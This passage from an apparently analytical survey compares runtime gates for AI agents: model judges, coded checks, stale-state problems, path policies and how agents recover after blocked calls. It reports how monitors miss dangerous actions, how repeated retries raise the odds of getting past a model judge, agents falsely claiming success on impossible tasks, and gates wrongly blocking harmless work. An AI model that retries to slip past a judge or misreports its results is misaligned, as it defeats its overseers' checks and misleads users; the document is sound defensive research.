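Comparing the action with the user's request would not have protected the phone, because the user asked for it to be microwaved. In Google's system, the company would have to add a rule against dangerous actions. A developer who installs a judge therefore has to decide what it should check: whether the user asked for the action, whether the action is safe, or whether the screen is ready. The same call can pass one of these checks and fail another.

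### Arithmetic, time, cost and inconsistency

*VerAct* (Nguyen, ICLR 2026) provides the most direct evidence against model judges. When language models verified their own actions, performance fell by 41%, which Nguyen attributes mainly to confusion about time (62.9%) and arithmetic errors (33.5%). In VerAct, a model proposes actions and a symbolic program verifies them. Over 28,080 episodes with four models, it achieved 80.1% success without violating a constraint, compared with 15.4% for guardrails that relied on generated code.

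The airline's 24-hour rule shows how a judge might go wrong. Suppose the traveller books in Lisbon at 23:30 on 2 November and asks to cancel from New York at 19:00 on 3 November. The clock times are 19.5 hours apart, but New York is five hours behind Lisbon, so 24.5 hours have passed and she is half an hour too late. A program that subtracts the two timestamps calculates this correctly.

The constraints Nguyen names are medication limits, financial thresholds and operational prerequisites. Code can test all of these, so the result is good evidence for testing them in code. It is much weaker evidence about whether a model can tell that the traveller wants to keep R7M4. As with Soteria, the zero violations largely follow from the design. *Grounding Generative Planners in Verifiable Logic* objects more broadly to safety checks that rely on "other unreliable LLMs", and proposes a deterministic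 logic component that gives the planning model the reasons its plan was unsafe.

Judges also cost money. A sample log entry from Google Cloud records 1,859 tokens for one verdict on a refund, 1,816 of them input. At the hypothetical prices used for the budget gate, the verdict would cost about 0.6 cents. Ten verdicts would cost about 6 cents, or an eighth of the airline's $0.50 budget for the run, and judging longer conversations would cost more.

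Delay depends heavily on the model and on how much text it generates. The general-purpose models that Shan and colleagues compared with StateMirror took 14 to 18 seconds per action, whereas Suh and colleagues' one-token verifier took about 1.5 seconds. According to IDM's *Security vendor bets on semantic AI to tame agent risk*, Rubrik says the small, purpose-built model it uses is five times faster than OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and more accurate at detecting violations. The claim deserves caution because it comes from Rubrik's internal benchmark.

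For inconsistency, Gutmans suggests having three agents vote and proceeding if all three approve. Suppose each judge wrongly allows a bad call 20% of the time and wrongly blocks a good one 5% of the time, and that their errors are independent:

| Rule for allowing the call | Bad calls allowed | Good calls blocked |
|---|---|---|
| One judge approves | 20% | 5% |
| At least two of three approve | 10.4% | 0.7% |
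| All three approve | 0.8% | 14.3% |

Requiring all three judges to approve a call stops almost every bad call but nearly triples the number of good calls blocked. A majority vote improves both rates, though the changes are smaller. Both methods triple the cost, and it is optimistic to assume that the judges make errors independently, because three copies of one model that read the same false claim about a manager's approval will probably all treat it as true.

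I think the best reply on the judges' behalf is to concede arithmetic and dates to ordinary code.

VerAct's count of zero violations covers only written constraints, and nobody wrote a rule against cancelling R7M4. If no program can catch the wrong cancellation, a model judge that catches it most of the time is an improvement, provided that the actions it wrongly blocks do no more harm than the mistakes it prevents would have done.

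### Checks first, judge second

This reply leads to a layered design, in which a program handles what it can decide and a judge handles the rest. For the airline, the order could be:

1. Reject the call if a name doesn't exist, the arguments break the schema, the budget is too small or a coded rule forbids it.
2. Allow it if it only reads the airline's own records.
3. Send everything else to the judge, together with the facts that the program has looked up.

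A call that passes the first step still needs approval. After the lookup for R7M4 succeeds, the cancellation goes to the judge, which can compare it with the traveller's message. The third step also reduces the judge's errors with time and arithmetic, because the program can give it "24.5 hours since booking" instead of two local times.

If a share u of the calls reaches the judge, the average cost per call is

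cost = c_program + u · c_judge

Suppose a run has ten calls: seven searches and lookups, one call with the nonexistent code R7K7, one booking and one cancellation. The judge evaluates only the booking and the cancellation. At 1,859 tokens per verdict, that takes 3,718 tokens, compared with 18,590 for judging all ten calls.

The second step needs care, because a call that changes nothing can still do harm. A web search, for instance, can reveal private information to an outside company through its search terms. The example therefore allows only reads of the airline's own records.

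Google combines many controls, but not in this order. Its judge inspects the model's response before the agent sends the call to the tool, so it may use tokens on a call that the tool's permission check would have refused anyway. Google Cloud presents the judge as an addition to permissions, rate limits and network security. Help Net Security's *Google mandates MCP or CLI access for Workspace AI agents* (2026) describes further layers for agents that use Google's office software, including checks of the organisation's permissions and user confirmation for sensitive operations such as sending an email.

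Another Google product does start with a check that needs little computation, though it audits records of runs and doesn't block individual calls. Help Net Security's *Google's new agent security system detects tool misuse, loops and rogue behavior* (2026) explains that a statistical pass scans all traffic and a language model examines only the flagged sessions. In the example, a user has an agent list a shop's inventory 100 items at a time until he has the whole catalogue. No call causes an error or breaks an explicit rule, but the number of repetitions is unusual, and the model then identifies the pattern as systematic scraping. This saves a great deal of computation, but the model never examines a session that looks normal, as the one with the cancellation of R7M4 would, since the cancellation would be one ordinary call in an ordinary conversation.

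Papers describe layered gates more often than they measure them. Suh and colleagues' verifier is partly layered, since a fixed list exempts read-only steps and a model judges the others, but they didn't measure what the exemption saves or misses. In Wang and colleagues' test of AgentSpec, people rather than a model reviewed the programs that the rules had flagged, and released some of them. This corrected false blocks, but the reviewers had no chance to catch bad programs that the rules had let through. An experiment to show what a model judge adds would have to run the same tasks with the checking program alone, the judge alone and both together, and count the wrong blocks and the bad calls in each case.

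## First dispute: which failures a per-step check cannot see

The three views of what to check rest on different guesses about how agents fail. If most failures are visible in the form of a single call, lookups and schema checks will catch them. If most are well-formed calls that break a rule, someone has to write the rules down. If most are plausible calls that miss what the user wanted, the check has to account for what the request means. Sorting recorded failures into these three kinds is one way to test the guesses.

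### How often the form of a call reveals the failure

Naik, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Guardian Agent Bench*, sorted the failures of six models on 580 office tasks, such as scheduling a meeting or listing a customer's orders. The agents had one to seven simulated tools. In 182 of the tasks, the tools misbehaved, for example by returning an error, leaving out data or including a hidden instruction. A run counted as correct only if its calls matched a reference sequence and its final answer was right. The best combination of model and agent framework averaged 74.8 out of 100.

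| Failure | Share of a model's failures | Example | What a gate needs to catch it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing call | 36–57% | creating a calendar event without checking for conflicts | the earlier calls and a rule about what must come first |
| Repeated call | 20–32% | calling the same unsuitable tool again | the earlier calls |
| Wrong tool | 13–25% | looking for free slots when the task is to check for conflicts | an understanding of the task |
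| Invalid or missing arguments | 5–17% | a date with slashes where the tool expects hyphens | the schema, in most cases |
| Wrong order | 1–4% | cancelling an order before checking whether it is eligible | the earlier calls and a rule about their order |

The ranges cover all six models on three frameworks. A schema check can therefore catch at most about one failure in six, and only about one in twenty for DeepSeek-V3.2. Even these figures overstate what it can catch, because the category includes wrong values in the right format.

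Missing calls are hard for any gate to catch because a gate runs only when the agent proposes a call. A gate on `create_event` can detect that the agent didn't check for conflicts first, but if the agent skips the last call of a task and tells the user that everything is done, no gate runs.

Some failures involve no bad call. On the LlamaIndex framework, Claude Opus 4.5 made the right calls in 81.8% of cases but got both the calls and the answer right in 73.7%. So in roughly three out of ten of its failures, the calls were right but the answer was wrong.

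Naik and colleagues draw two conclusions that their numbers only partly support. The first is that stronger models leave out calls while weaker ones choose or repeat the wrong ones. But missing calls make up 55% of the failures of GPT-OSS-120B, one of the two weakest models, and only 46% to 48% of those of Claude Opus 4.5, one of the strongest. The second is that sequential reasoning is solved, because models rarely make calls in the wrong order. Yet Claude Opus 4.5's average score falls from 82.3 on tasks with one sequential turn to 51.2 on tasks with seven. A skipped step counts as a missing call and not as wrong order, so the wrong-order count leaves out some failures of sequential reasoning.

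### Three guardrails on the same tasks

Naik and colleagues then placed three guardrails in front of the tools. One checks the arguments, one looks for a required tool that the agent has skipped, and one looks for irrelevant or redundant calls. All three are model judges, although the paper describes them as rule-based. Each runs on Claude Sonnet 4.5, which reads the conversation, the list of tools and the proposed calls. When a guardrail flags a problem, the agent receives the reason and revises its plan. After two failed retries, the gate blocks the call and alerts a person.

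With Claude Opus 4.5, the guardrails turned 30 of 151 failed tasks into successes and 2 of 429 successful tasks into failures. Because model output varies, a plain rerun would also turn some failures into successes, but it would turn about as many successes into failures. Only two tasks changed from success to failure here, so the guardrails probably caused most of the 30 recoveries. Across the six models, the guardrails raised the score by 2.8 to 7.7 points, while safety instructions in the prompt changed it by −0.3 to +5.5 points.

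The result provides little evidence about structural checks because Naik and colleagues ran the three guardrails together, so the contribution of the argument check is unknown. Claude Sonnet 4.5 also wrote the tasks and graded the runs, which may have made the guardrails fit the grader's criteria unusually well. With all three guardrails running, 121 of the 151 failures remained.

The shares in the table would differ for other agents and tools. The coding agents that Shan and colleagues studied named things that didn't exist in 7.9% of their calls, because a code repository has thousands of files and names that an agent can get wrong. In the airline tests by Reddy and colleagues, 78% of a cheap model's failures were silent, because the airline's tools carry out forbidden calls. Their schema gate never fired on 200 BFCL entries. Naik and colleagues' agents had few tools and identifiers to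 confuse, and every skipped lookup counted as a failure when compared with the reference sequence. The figures also count different things (calls, failures and test entries), so averaging them wouldn't give a general answer. To find out which view fits an agent, a developer has to sort a sample of that agent's own failures.

### The state changes after the check

A correct check can be out of date by the time the action takes effect. Suppose the gate looks up the Flex fare, finds a seat at $380 and allows `book_flight`, but the price rises to $430 before the booking reaches the database. Programmers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use problem. *Atomicity for Agents* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes the classic case from operating systems, in which a privileged program checks whether a user may access a file and then opens the file by name. Between the two steps, an attacker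 makes the name point to a different file.

An agent has two such intervals. The model takes seconds to choose an action after reading the state, and the gate takes milliseconds to pass the call on after reading the state again. A gate that looks up current records therefore covers most of the first interval, but not the short one after its own lookup.

Lilienthal and Hong (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, describe their work as the first study of the problem in language-model agents. They took 66 banking, travel and office tasks from an existing benchmark and judged by hand that 56 contain a call that relies on something an earlier call has read. This counts opportunities for the problem, not cases in which the data really changed. They tried three remedies:

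- Rewriting the user's prompt reduced the number of vulnerable plans only from 55 to 53.
- A monitor that watches for risky pairs of tools recognised 25% of the vulnerable reference sequences, but only 14% of the vulnerable sequences that the agent itself planned.
- Fusing two tools into one call cut the average interval between them from 1.70 to 0.07 seconds.

With all three in place, the share of executed runs with a vulnerability fell from 12% to 8%. The 12% is hard to reconcile with 55 vulnerable plans out of 66, and presumably counts only what the weak monitor flagged. Fusing the tools helped most, but it still leaves a gap of 0.07 seconds unless the fused tool does its work in a single database transaction.

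Jiang and colleagues tested what happens when the data does change. They ran ten open-source browser agents on nine constructed pages and five real websites that changed after the agent looked at the page and before it acted. The changes affected the layout, the data, or something that expires, such as a one-time password, and every agent failed on at least one of these three kinds. In one task, the agent was supposed to buy a ticket if it cost at most $600, but the page showed $500 when the agent looked and $700 when it clicked. In another, a subscription window appeared on top of a link, and the agent clicked the window instead. Agents that select page elements by identifier often avoided this second mistake, because a link keeps its identifier when something covers it, but they were no safer against the price change.

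As a remedy, Jiang and colleagues record changes to the page while the model runs and check the record just before the click. This shortens the interval between check and click from seconds to roughly a tenth of a second. But any recorded change cancels the action and alerts the user, so a page with a live news ticker could cause repeated false blocks.

A stale reading can also spoil an answer, where there is no action for a gate to inspect. Liu, Fang and Qian (2026), in *When Agent Context Goes Stale*, call an observation oᵢ stale at step j if it is still in the model's context C but reading the same resource R again would give a different result:

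stale(oᵢ, j) ⇔ oᵢ ∈ Cʲ ∧ oᵢ ≠ readⱼ(R)

Concord's developers built 40 tasks in which a file changed right after the agent read it. Three current models each gave the right answer in only 15 to 24 of them. A warning that the file had changed raised this to between 23 and 31. The developers' program, Concord, links each tool result in the conversation to its source. When the source changes, Concord either corrects the text in the conversation or removes it and has the agent read the file again. With Concord, all three models solved all 40 tasks and used fewer tokens than without any remedy. However, Concord can only react to changes it detects, and in this test every change came through a channel it was monitoring.

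### Moving the check into the write

For a database, the most direct remedy is to make the check part of the write. An invented command for the last Flex seat could look like this:

```sql
UPDATE seats
SET    passenger = 'traveller'
WHERE  seat = '14C'
  AND  passenger IS NULL
  AND  price <= 400;
```

The database tests the conditions and books the seat in one indivisible operation. If the price has risen above $400, the command changes nothing, and the harness can return the reason to the agent.

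Zheng, Long and colleagues (2026), in *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe*, compared this method with the alternatives on the PostgreSQL database. They tested sixteen operations, such as deleting a file or granting a role, and had another program change the data just before the write. Some of the changes made the action unsafe, while others were harmless, such as an entry for the auditors.

| Method | Unsafe writes, share of all decisions | Harmless changes that led to a block | Median time |
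|---|---|---|---|
| No check | 45.5% | 0% | 0.22 ms |
| Check, then a separate write | 45.5% | 0% | 0.30 ms |
| Version number recorded by the harness | 0% | 80% | 0.10 ms |
| Condition inside the write | 0% | 0% | 0.19 ms |
| Serializable transaction | 0% | 0% | 0.68 ms |
| Lock on the record | 0% | 0% | 0.52 ms |

The version number changes with every edit to the record, so this method also blocks most actions that follow a harmless edit. Serializable transactions make the database behave as if they ran one after another, and the harness retries when two conflict.

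An ordinary gate runs the separate check, which here worked no better than having no check. The 45.5% is every case in which the change had made the action unsafe. But Zheng and colleagues had timed each change so that the gate would miss it. When they instead let up to sixteen programs write at random times, unsafe writes occurred in at most 0.2% of attempts with the separate check. Without a check, the rate reached 66% in one of these settings. A lookup immediately before the call is therefore nearly sufficient for ordinary accidents. The stronger methods are worth the trouble when an attacker can choose the moment or when a single wrong write would be very harmful.

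The version number has to come from the harness. When the models supplied it themselves, 4.9% of decisions ended in an unsafe write. Some models, especially Phi-4-mini, often wrote a different number from the one they had been shown, and sometimes that number happened to match the changed record.

A condition inside the write protects only what it mentions. Zheng and colleagues tried five hazards that their conditions didn't cover, and all five got through. In one, another job started using a file that the agent was about to delete, and the database recorded this in a different table. Adding that table to the condition helped if the new entry was already complete, but not if the other job was still writing it. To prevent that, both programs had to take the same lock first. Permissions held in a separate service caused a similar problem, because someone could revoke a permission after the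 service had confirmed it.

Many actions, such as sending an email or booking through another company's website, can't be part of a transaction. *AstronOS* (2026), a design for running long agent tasks, compares the state version again when it commits a step, so a passed check doesn't count if the state has since changed. But this guarantee covers only its own records, not what a tool does outside them. For outside actions, the agent depends on the conditions the other side accepts. The `max_price` argument of `book_flight` is such a condition if the airline compares it with the price at the moment of sale.

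In most of these studies, the researchers arranged the changes. The five real websites that Jiang and colleagues used changed on their own, but five sites are too few to show how often this happens in general. So none of the studies gives a rate for real use. An operator could measure it by logging a record's version when the gate reads it and again when the write takes effect, then counting how often the versions differ and the new state would have changed the gate's verdict.

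### Every step passes and the sequence fails

A series of acceptable actions can add up to an unacceptable one. Besides the purchases that together exceed a budget, Barke and Murali mention meetings that are each valid but overlap. Suppose an agent may spend $250 on one purchase and $500 a day. It buys items for $220, $180 and $150. Each purchase is within the limit for a single item, but the total is $550. Or it schedules one meeting from 10:00 to 11:00 and another from 10:30 to 11:30. Two meetings overlap exactly when

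start₁ < end₂ and start₂ < end₁

and neither call contains all four times.

A gate that inspects one call at a time can still stop both mistakes if it has access to a running total of purchases and the meeting calendar. If several agents buy at once, the gate also has to reserve each amount before the purchase, as with a shared token budget.

Other sequences need a richer memory. Reading a customer database is normal, and so is sending an email to an outside address, but an email sent after the agent has read confidential records may be a leak. Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy (2026), in *Runtime Governance for AI Agents*, therefore define a policy over the whole path of a run:

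π(A, P, s\*, Σ) → [0, 1]

Here A is the agent with its registered purpose, P is the list of steps so far, s\* is the proposed action, and Σ holds facts shared by all of the organisation's agents. The result is the probability that the action would violate the policy. Ordinary access control is a special case that depends only on the agent and the type of action. An instruction in the prompt is not a policy in this sense, because it makes a bad path less likely without evaluating the path.

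Their policy against leaks, for example, uses a sensitivity level for each data source. If the agent proposes to send something outside, the policy returns the highest level the agent has read so far divided by the highest level possible. Otherwise it returns 0. An agent whose most sensitive record so far is level 3 on a scale up to 5 scores 0.6 for any outside email. The gate doesn't have to reread the whole run to compute this. After every step, it can update a few stored values, such as the highest sensitivity so far, the number of steps and whether a person has given approval.

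The shared facts Σ matter when no single agent's path contains the violation. A bank may have one agent advising on a pending deal and another trading, with a barrier between their departments. If the advising agent reads the deal data and then delegates a task to the trading agent, each may be acting within its own permissions. Only a gate with a record of what both agents have accessed can detect that the barrier has failed.

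Kaptein and colleagues combine the scores of several policies into one:

v = 1 − ∏ⱼ (1 − πⱼ)

With scores of 0.6 and 0.3, v is 1 − 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.72. This equals the probability of at least one violation only if the policies are independent. Two policies that react to the same customer data would count the same risk twice. Small scores also add up, so twenty policies that each return 0.05 give a v of 0.64, which could stop an action that no single policy scores as risky. Kaptein and colleagues recognise this second problem and recommend first running new policies without enforcing them.

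The paper makes an argument and reports no experiments. It describes an implementation from Kaptein and Khan's own company, Kyvvu. The implementation treats the scores as a measure of severity, because nobody has yet compared them with actual violation rates.

A path policy also depends on what the log records. If an agent writes a script and runs it as one step, the policy can't detect a violation inside the script. Barke and Murali describe an agent that reads an email, leaks a password and then sends a proper reply. A log with entries only for reading and sending email would look fine. They also show that one run can produce two different logs. Suppose a rule forbids taking a file that is already in use, and an agent hands its file to a sub-agent. The run breaks the rule only if the log records the release after the sub-agent starts.

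The policy also uses only what has happened so far, so it can't be used to check whether a booking will follow the premature cancellation of R7K2. A rule that requires booking first helps only if someone has foreseen the problem. Kaptein and colleagues suggest simulating how the run might continue and scoring the result, but they leave open whether this can be made reliable.

To find out how much sequences matter, researchers could sample failed runs and determine the least information a fixed rule would have needed to catch each failure: the call alone, the current state, the agent's earlier steps, or the steps of other agents. Naik and colleagues' figures suggest that a rule would need the earlier steps to catch a large share of failures, since missing and repeated calls together make up between two-thirds and four-fifths of each model's failures. But their categories don't separate a call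 missing in the middle of a task, which a path rule could catch at the next step, from one missing at the end.

### What a monitor that can only stop a run cannot enforce

A gate cannot enforce some requirements, however much history it stores. In *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), the computer scientist Fred Schneider proved that a monitor can enforce only safety properties if it watches a run step by step and its only possible action is to stop the run. Zheng and colleagues mention this link between monitors and safety properties as background to their own guards.

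"Safety" has a technical meaning here. A set P of acceptable runs is a safety property if every unacceptable run has a finite beginning that no continuation could make acceptable. For example, "the agent never cancels a ticket after the first flight" is a safety property, because after one such cancellation, nothing the agent does later can make the run acceptable.

The core of the proof is short:

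1. Suppose a monitor enforces P, and take any unacceptable run. The monitor must stop it after some finite number of steps.
2. At that point the monitor has seen only those steps, so it would also stop every other run that begins in the same way.
3. If one of those other runs were acceptable, the monitor would be stopping an acceptable run, which it must not do.
4. So every run with this beginning is unacceptable, and that is the definition of a safety property.

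The requirement "The traveller gets her ticket" doesn't meet the definition. After 12 searches without a booking, or even 1,000, the agent could still book on the next step. No initial part of a run proves that the task will fail, and a monitor that stops the run makes failure certain. Computer scientists call a requirement that something good eventually happens a liveness property.

Adding a deadline turns the goal into a safety property, because "She has a ticket within 25 turns" is violated once 25 turns pass without a ticket. A step budget sets this kind of deadline for an agent that never finishes. It ends the run on time but doesn't get her a ticket.

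The theorem doesn't favour any of the three views, because a model judge that can only allow or block has the same limit as a coded rule. The theorem also doesn't imply that a monitor can enforce every safety property. For example, "The agent never cancels a trip that the traveller wants to keep" is a safety property, because a single wrong cancellation breaks it. But as with R7M4, the reservation table doesn't show what the traveller wants to keep. The views disagree about requirements of this kind, since a model judge can at least read the traveller's message.

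Other requirements do not meet the definition because checking them means comparing runs. One that Barke and Murali list is that an agent's output must not depend on content from an unreliable source. Finding out whether an advertisement influenced the choice of flight, for example, would take a second run without the advertisement. A monitor can instead enforce a stricter rule, such as "no booking after reading an untrusted page", but that would also block many harmless bookings.

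Real gates can do more than stop a run. Jay Ligatti, Lujo Bauer and David Walker later showed that monitors that can withhold or insert actions can enforce more than safety properties. The airline's harness could hold back the cancellation of R7K2 until a new booking has succeeded. The traveller would never be without a ticket, although she might not get the new one. Khosravi and Huo's program went further by carrying out the remaining checks itself. The guardrails of Naik and colleagues are in between, because they can report to the agent which call is missing, but the agent has to make it.

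How much this limit matters depends on how many runs break no rule and still fail. Soteria's tests give a rough idea, because its monitor let no violation through. GPT-5.4-mini still failed 40% of the airline tasks, and Claude Opus 4.6 failed 12%. Interpreting these numbers would require reading the failed runs and recording whether the agent gave up, ran out of budget, could not get past a block, or did something permitted but wrong. A better rule or a judge might have caught a permitted but wrong action, but a gate that can only block actions could not have helped if the agent gave up.

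## Second dispute: what blocking costs and whether agents recover

Any gate will sometimes block a call that should have run. Supporters and critics of strict gates disagree about whether the harm these gates prevent outweighs the work they stop. For a particular gate, the answer depends on how often it wrongly blocks a call and what the agent does afterward.

### Why a precise check can disappoint

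StateMirror's precision of 94% comes from a test set in which 1,401 of 2,508 actions were invalid. In the older SWE-agent runs, only 7.9% of calls were. This difference matters because precision depends on how common bad calls are. If r is the recall, f the share of valid calls that the detector wrongly flags, and b the share of calls that are invalid, then

precision = r·b / (r·b + f·(1 − b))

StateMirror flagged 64 of the 1,107 valid actions, so f is 5.8%, and r is 0.722. If 79 of 1,000 calls were invalid, it would flag 57 of them and 53 of the 921 valid calls, so only about 52% of its warnings would be right.

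A test set with few valid calls can also make a detector look better than it is. Shan and colleagues tested StateMirror on 866 calls from successful runs, 823 of them invalid. Precision rose to 98.9%, even though the detector wrongly flagged about 5 of the 43 valid calls, twice the earlier rate.

In live use, 46 of StateMirror's 50 warnings (92%) were followed by a failure, compared with the 52% estimate. With f at 5.8%, it would have raised more than 200 false alarms in 3,829 actions, but it raised at most four. This is probably because every action in the test set, valid or not, had left signs of an error in the record, and ordinary valid actions, such as listing a directory, are much easier to classify. The 52% is therefore probably too low, although 50 warnings are a small sample. A developer can measure both b and f by running the gate on the agent's real calls with blocking turned off.

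### The price of a wrong block

Low precision can be acceptable if wrong blocks are cheap. Let q be the probability that a flagged call is bad, L the loss if a bad call runs, and C the cost of blocking a good one. Blocking pays when

q·L > (1 − q)·C, or equivalently q > C / (C + L)

If a wrong cancellation costs the traveller $480 and a needless question costs her the equivalent of $5, the gate should step in when q is above about 1%. A missing import sets a coding agent back only a few steps, and a wrong block may set it back almost as many, so q has to be much higher before the gate should step in.

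In Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, a deployed model judge blocked 0.4% of harmless actions in a sample of 10,000 real tool calls by employees and missed 17% of 52 dangerous actions from real sessions. At these rates, if one call in 1,000 were dangerous, about five out of six blocks would be wrong. Anthropic considers this tolerable because the agent usually needs only one retry after a wrong block. If every block ended the session, the tool would be close to unusable, since a session with 200 harmless calls has a 55% chance of at least one wrong block, assuming independent errors.

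Wrong blocks reduce task success much more when the rules exclude a whole type of action that the tasks require. *LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) presents a gate with rules written in the proof language Lean. On DTap, a benchmark of attacks on agents, the gate let the agent read records but not change them. The success rate of direct attacks fell from 57.9% to 5.9%, but success on harmless tasks fell from 53.1% to 12.5%. In the telecom part, where harmless tasks rarely change anything, success on those tasks stayed at about 75%.

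*NOMOS* (2026), which compiles written policies into gates, found a similar split. Its gates made an agent more reliable on the airline tasks, where a forbidden change already counts as a failure. On another benchmark, where legitimate work can look exactly like an attack, they lowered success on harmless tasks by up to 76 percentage points. The losses were smaller for *SkillGuard* (2026), which blocks everything that a skill's permission list leaves out. Task success fell by 6.5% overall because OpenAI's Codex did worse, while Claude Code and Gemini CLI did as well as before.

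A correct block can also save money. The gate in *CURA* (2026) checks whether a task is possible before a computer-use agent starts it. It refused 20 of 27 impossible tasks and no possible ones. Those 20 refusals together cost less than one average task. Each of the seven impossible tasks it let through cost 2.8 times as much as an average task, and the agent falsely claimed success on all seven.

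### When the gate is unsure or broken

A gate that can't reach a verdict has four options:

| Response | Example at the airline | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Allow | a flight search while the rule service is down | a bad call runs unchecked |
| Allow with a warning | a booking for an unusually distant date | the booking is made before the agent reads the warning |
| Reject | a cancellation when part of the record is missing | a customer can't get a legitimate cancellation |
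| Ask a person | a large refund that no rule covers | delay, or approval out of habit |

Allowing the call (failing open) suits a coding agent because a command that refers to a missing file usually produces an error and does no damage. Rejecting the call (failing closed) is better for an irreversible cancellation.

Failing closed takes care to program, because a gate can treat a missing fact as a favourable one, as the solver could when nothing showed whether the traveller had flown. LeanGuard avoids this by treating missing or malformed data as an error rather than as "false", and by allowing a call only if every relevant rule evaluates without an error. This precaution also blocks calls when the software connecting LeanGuard to a benchmark fails, which accounted for 72 of the 1,702 calls it stopped on τ²-bench.

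An outage of the gate affects every call at once. If the gate fails closed, the agent can't change anything and the operator soon notices. If it fails open, the agent has no protection but seems to work normally, so the operator needs an alarm.

Asking a person is less safe than it seems because people who see many requests stop reading them. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a test with 1,053 paid testers. During each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it, while the model judge blocked 89% of the same commands. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests.

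These are a company's figures about its own product, and the testers may have been less careful than they would be with their own code. Even so, the decline over a session is a good reason to ask rarely and save questions for actions that can't be undone.

### What the agent reads after a rejection

Woo, Conde and Reviriego (2026), in *Same Error, Different Recovery*, classify errors by what the agent should do next. If the error is temporary, the agent should repeat the call. If the error identifies a value to change, the agent should correct it. If nothing the agent does can help, it should stop and tell the user. The same distinction works for gates, but the agent can't tell the cases apart if the gate returns only "denied". A seat that another agent has locked may be free in a minute, so the agent can retry. The code R7K7 needs correcting. If a cancellation is forbidden, the agent should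 explain this to the traveller.

Zheng and colleagues measured how much the wording of the notice matters. After their gate blocked a write because the data had changed, four small models received one of four notices and chose what to do. Retrying the write was unsafe in every case.

| Notice | Share that tried again |
|---|---|
| The version changed, with a possibly outdated copy of the record | 48.2% |
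| The version changed, with the current record | 26.6% |
| A precondition failed, with the current record | 5.2% |
| The condition that failed, with its current value | 1.6% |

Most of the improvement came from giving the agent the current record and telling it that a precondition had failed. Also telling it which precondition had failed added a little more, but less than the five points Zheng and colleagues had set in advance as a meaningful difference.

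Sankar and colleagues compared a bare denial with one that names the broken rule and adds a hint, such as "ask the customer to confirm the exchange". Five Qwen models attempted 278 τ²-bench tasks under each condition.

| | No gate | Bare denial | Denial with rule and hint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks solved | 72.7% | 68.9% | 70.9% |
| Blocked calls | – | 983 | 719 |
| Denied actions that the agent later carried out properly | – | 34 (5.5%) | 48 (9.1%) |

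The explanation reduced the number of blocked calls and helped agents recover, but its effect on the number of tasks solved could be due to chance (p = 0.13). Agents recovered much less often from LeanGuard's denials than from StateMirror's warnings, after which they repaired 95% of invalid calls. An agent can correct a file name by itself, but many of the calls LeanGuard denied needed the customer's consent or had no permitted alternative.

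The gate also stopped far more calls than it needed to. Without the gate, at least 33 forbidden calls changed the database. Many of the 983 blocked calls, such as those to tools that only the customer can use, would presumably have changed nothing. Across both kinds of denial, 164 calls broke no rules except two that Sankar and colleagues had made stricter than the benchmark's own policy.

An explanation can make things worse if it suggests something the agent can't do. Xu and Wu (2026), in *MCP Error Messages Written for Developers Hurt the Most Capable Agents Most*, tested error messages from tools on five recent OpenAI models. The table gives the share of tasks in which the agent recovered:

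| Failure | "Operation failed" | Cause only | Cause and a usable tool call | Cause and an impossible step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing argument | 86% | 88% | 88% | 86% |
| Expired login | 61% | 82% | 84% | 45% |
| Missing permission | 0% | 0% | 53% | 0% |
| Rate limit reached | 59% | 5% | 88% | 8% |

The wording hardly mattered when the mistake was in the call itself, because the agent could find the mistake without help. But when the login had expired, a suggestion to run a terminal command led many agents to give up, although they had a login tool. GPT-6 Astra recovered 75% of the time when told only the cause, and 6% of the time when also given the suggestion.

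The rate-limit row needs some caution because an immediate retry always worked in the test, so agents could score well by ignoring the limit. But the general lesson also applies to gates. If the airline wants the replacement ticket booked before the cancellation, "Call `book_flight` first" is more useful to the agent than "Contact the policy team".

*Outcome Monitors* (2026) tested messages that list several ways to recover after a tool has silently failed. In a test specified in advance, the share of tasks completed rose from 10.9% to 28.1%. The agents switched to a listed substitute in about half of the cases.

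*What Stops a Small Language Model From Driving a Database Agent* (2026) found that a small model could fail to repair a call even when the error message contained everything it needed. One possible reason is that the failed call is still in the conversation and the model copies it. But when Woo and colleagues removed the failed call, Llama models became much worse at deciding when to stop. Keeping the call and repeating the error in a new user message avoided this. On one benchmark, this method raised success after visible errors by 14.2 points for models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and 10.5 points for larger ones, but on another it made no measurable difference.

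A gate could also work out the correction itself. Sankar and colleagues wrote a program that searches for a small change to the arguments that would make a denied call permissible. Of 1,613 denials, 252 were due to argument values, and the program found a permitted version for 88 of these, typically in 2 milliseconds. Most of the corrected calls sent a refund to the original payment method. The search ran after the experiment, so the agents never received the corrections, and the effect on their success is unknown.

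### Retries and escalation

Without an explanation, agents often repeat the blocked call. Qwen3.5-2B made 271 blocked calls for 141 different actions, or 1.9 attempts per action. With the rule and the hint, this fell to 1.4.

A coded rule always gives the same verdict on the same call in the same state, so repeating the call only wastes tokens. With a model judge, each new version of a bad action is another chance to get through. If the judge misses 17% of dangerous actions and its errors are independent, there is a 43% chance that at least one of three attempts gets through. The real figure is probably lower, since a judge that blocks a dangerous action once will often block it again, but the number of attempts still needs a limit.

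When auto mode denies an action, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to look for a safer approach rather than work around the block. After three denials in a row or 20 in a session, a person takes over. The first limit catches an agent stuck on one action, while the second also catches one that keeps returning to forbidden actions between permitted ones. If no person is present, the process ends, which may leave a task half finished.

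Agents can also abandon feasible work after a block. *AgentGuard* (2026), which learns rules for coding agents from abnormal runs, identifies this as the main remaining problem and reports that 55 of 300 guarded runs lost useful work. A rejection message could make agents less likely to give up by stating what is still allowed, for example "You can't cancel R7K2, but you can change its date."

### An account from American Express

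In *Improving Correctness in Agentic AI with Execution Guardrails* (July 2026), American Express gives its own account of a similar design for financial workflows. Before a call reaches another system, the gate checks that the required earlier steps are complete, that the call comes at the right point in the workflow, and that the agent hasn't exceeded a limit on executions or retries. If an agent tries to execute a transfer before it has been approved, the gate rejects the call and names the missing step. The agent can then complete that step, change its plan or escalate.

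The account describes what a large company thinks a rejection should contain, but it has no figures on wrong blocks, recovery or completed tasks, so it can't settle whether the design works well in practice.

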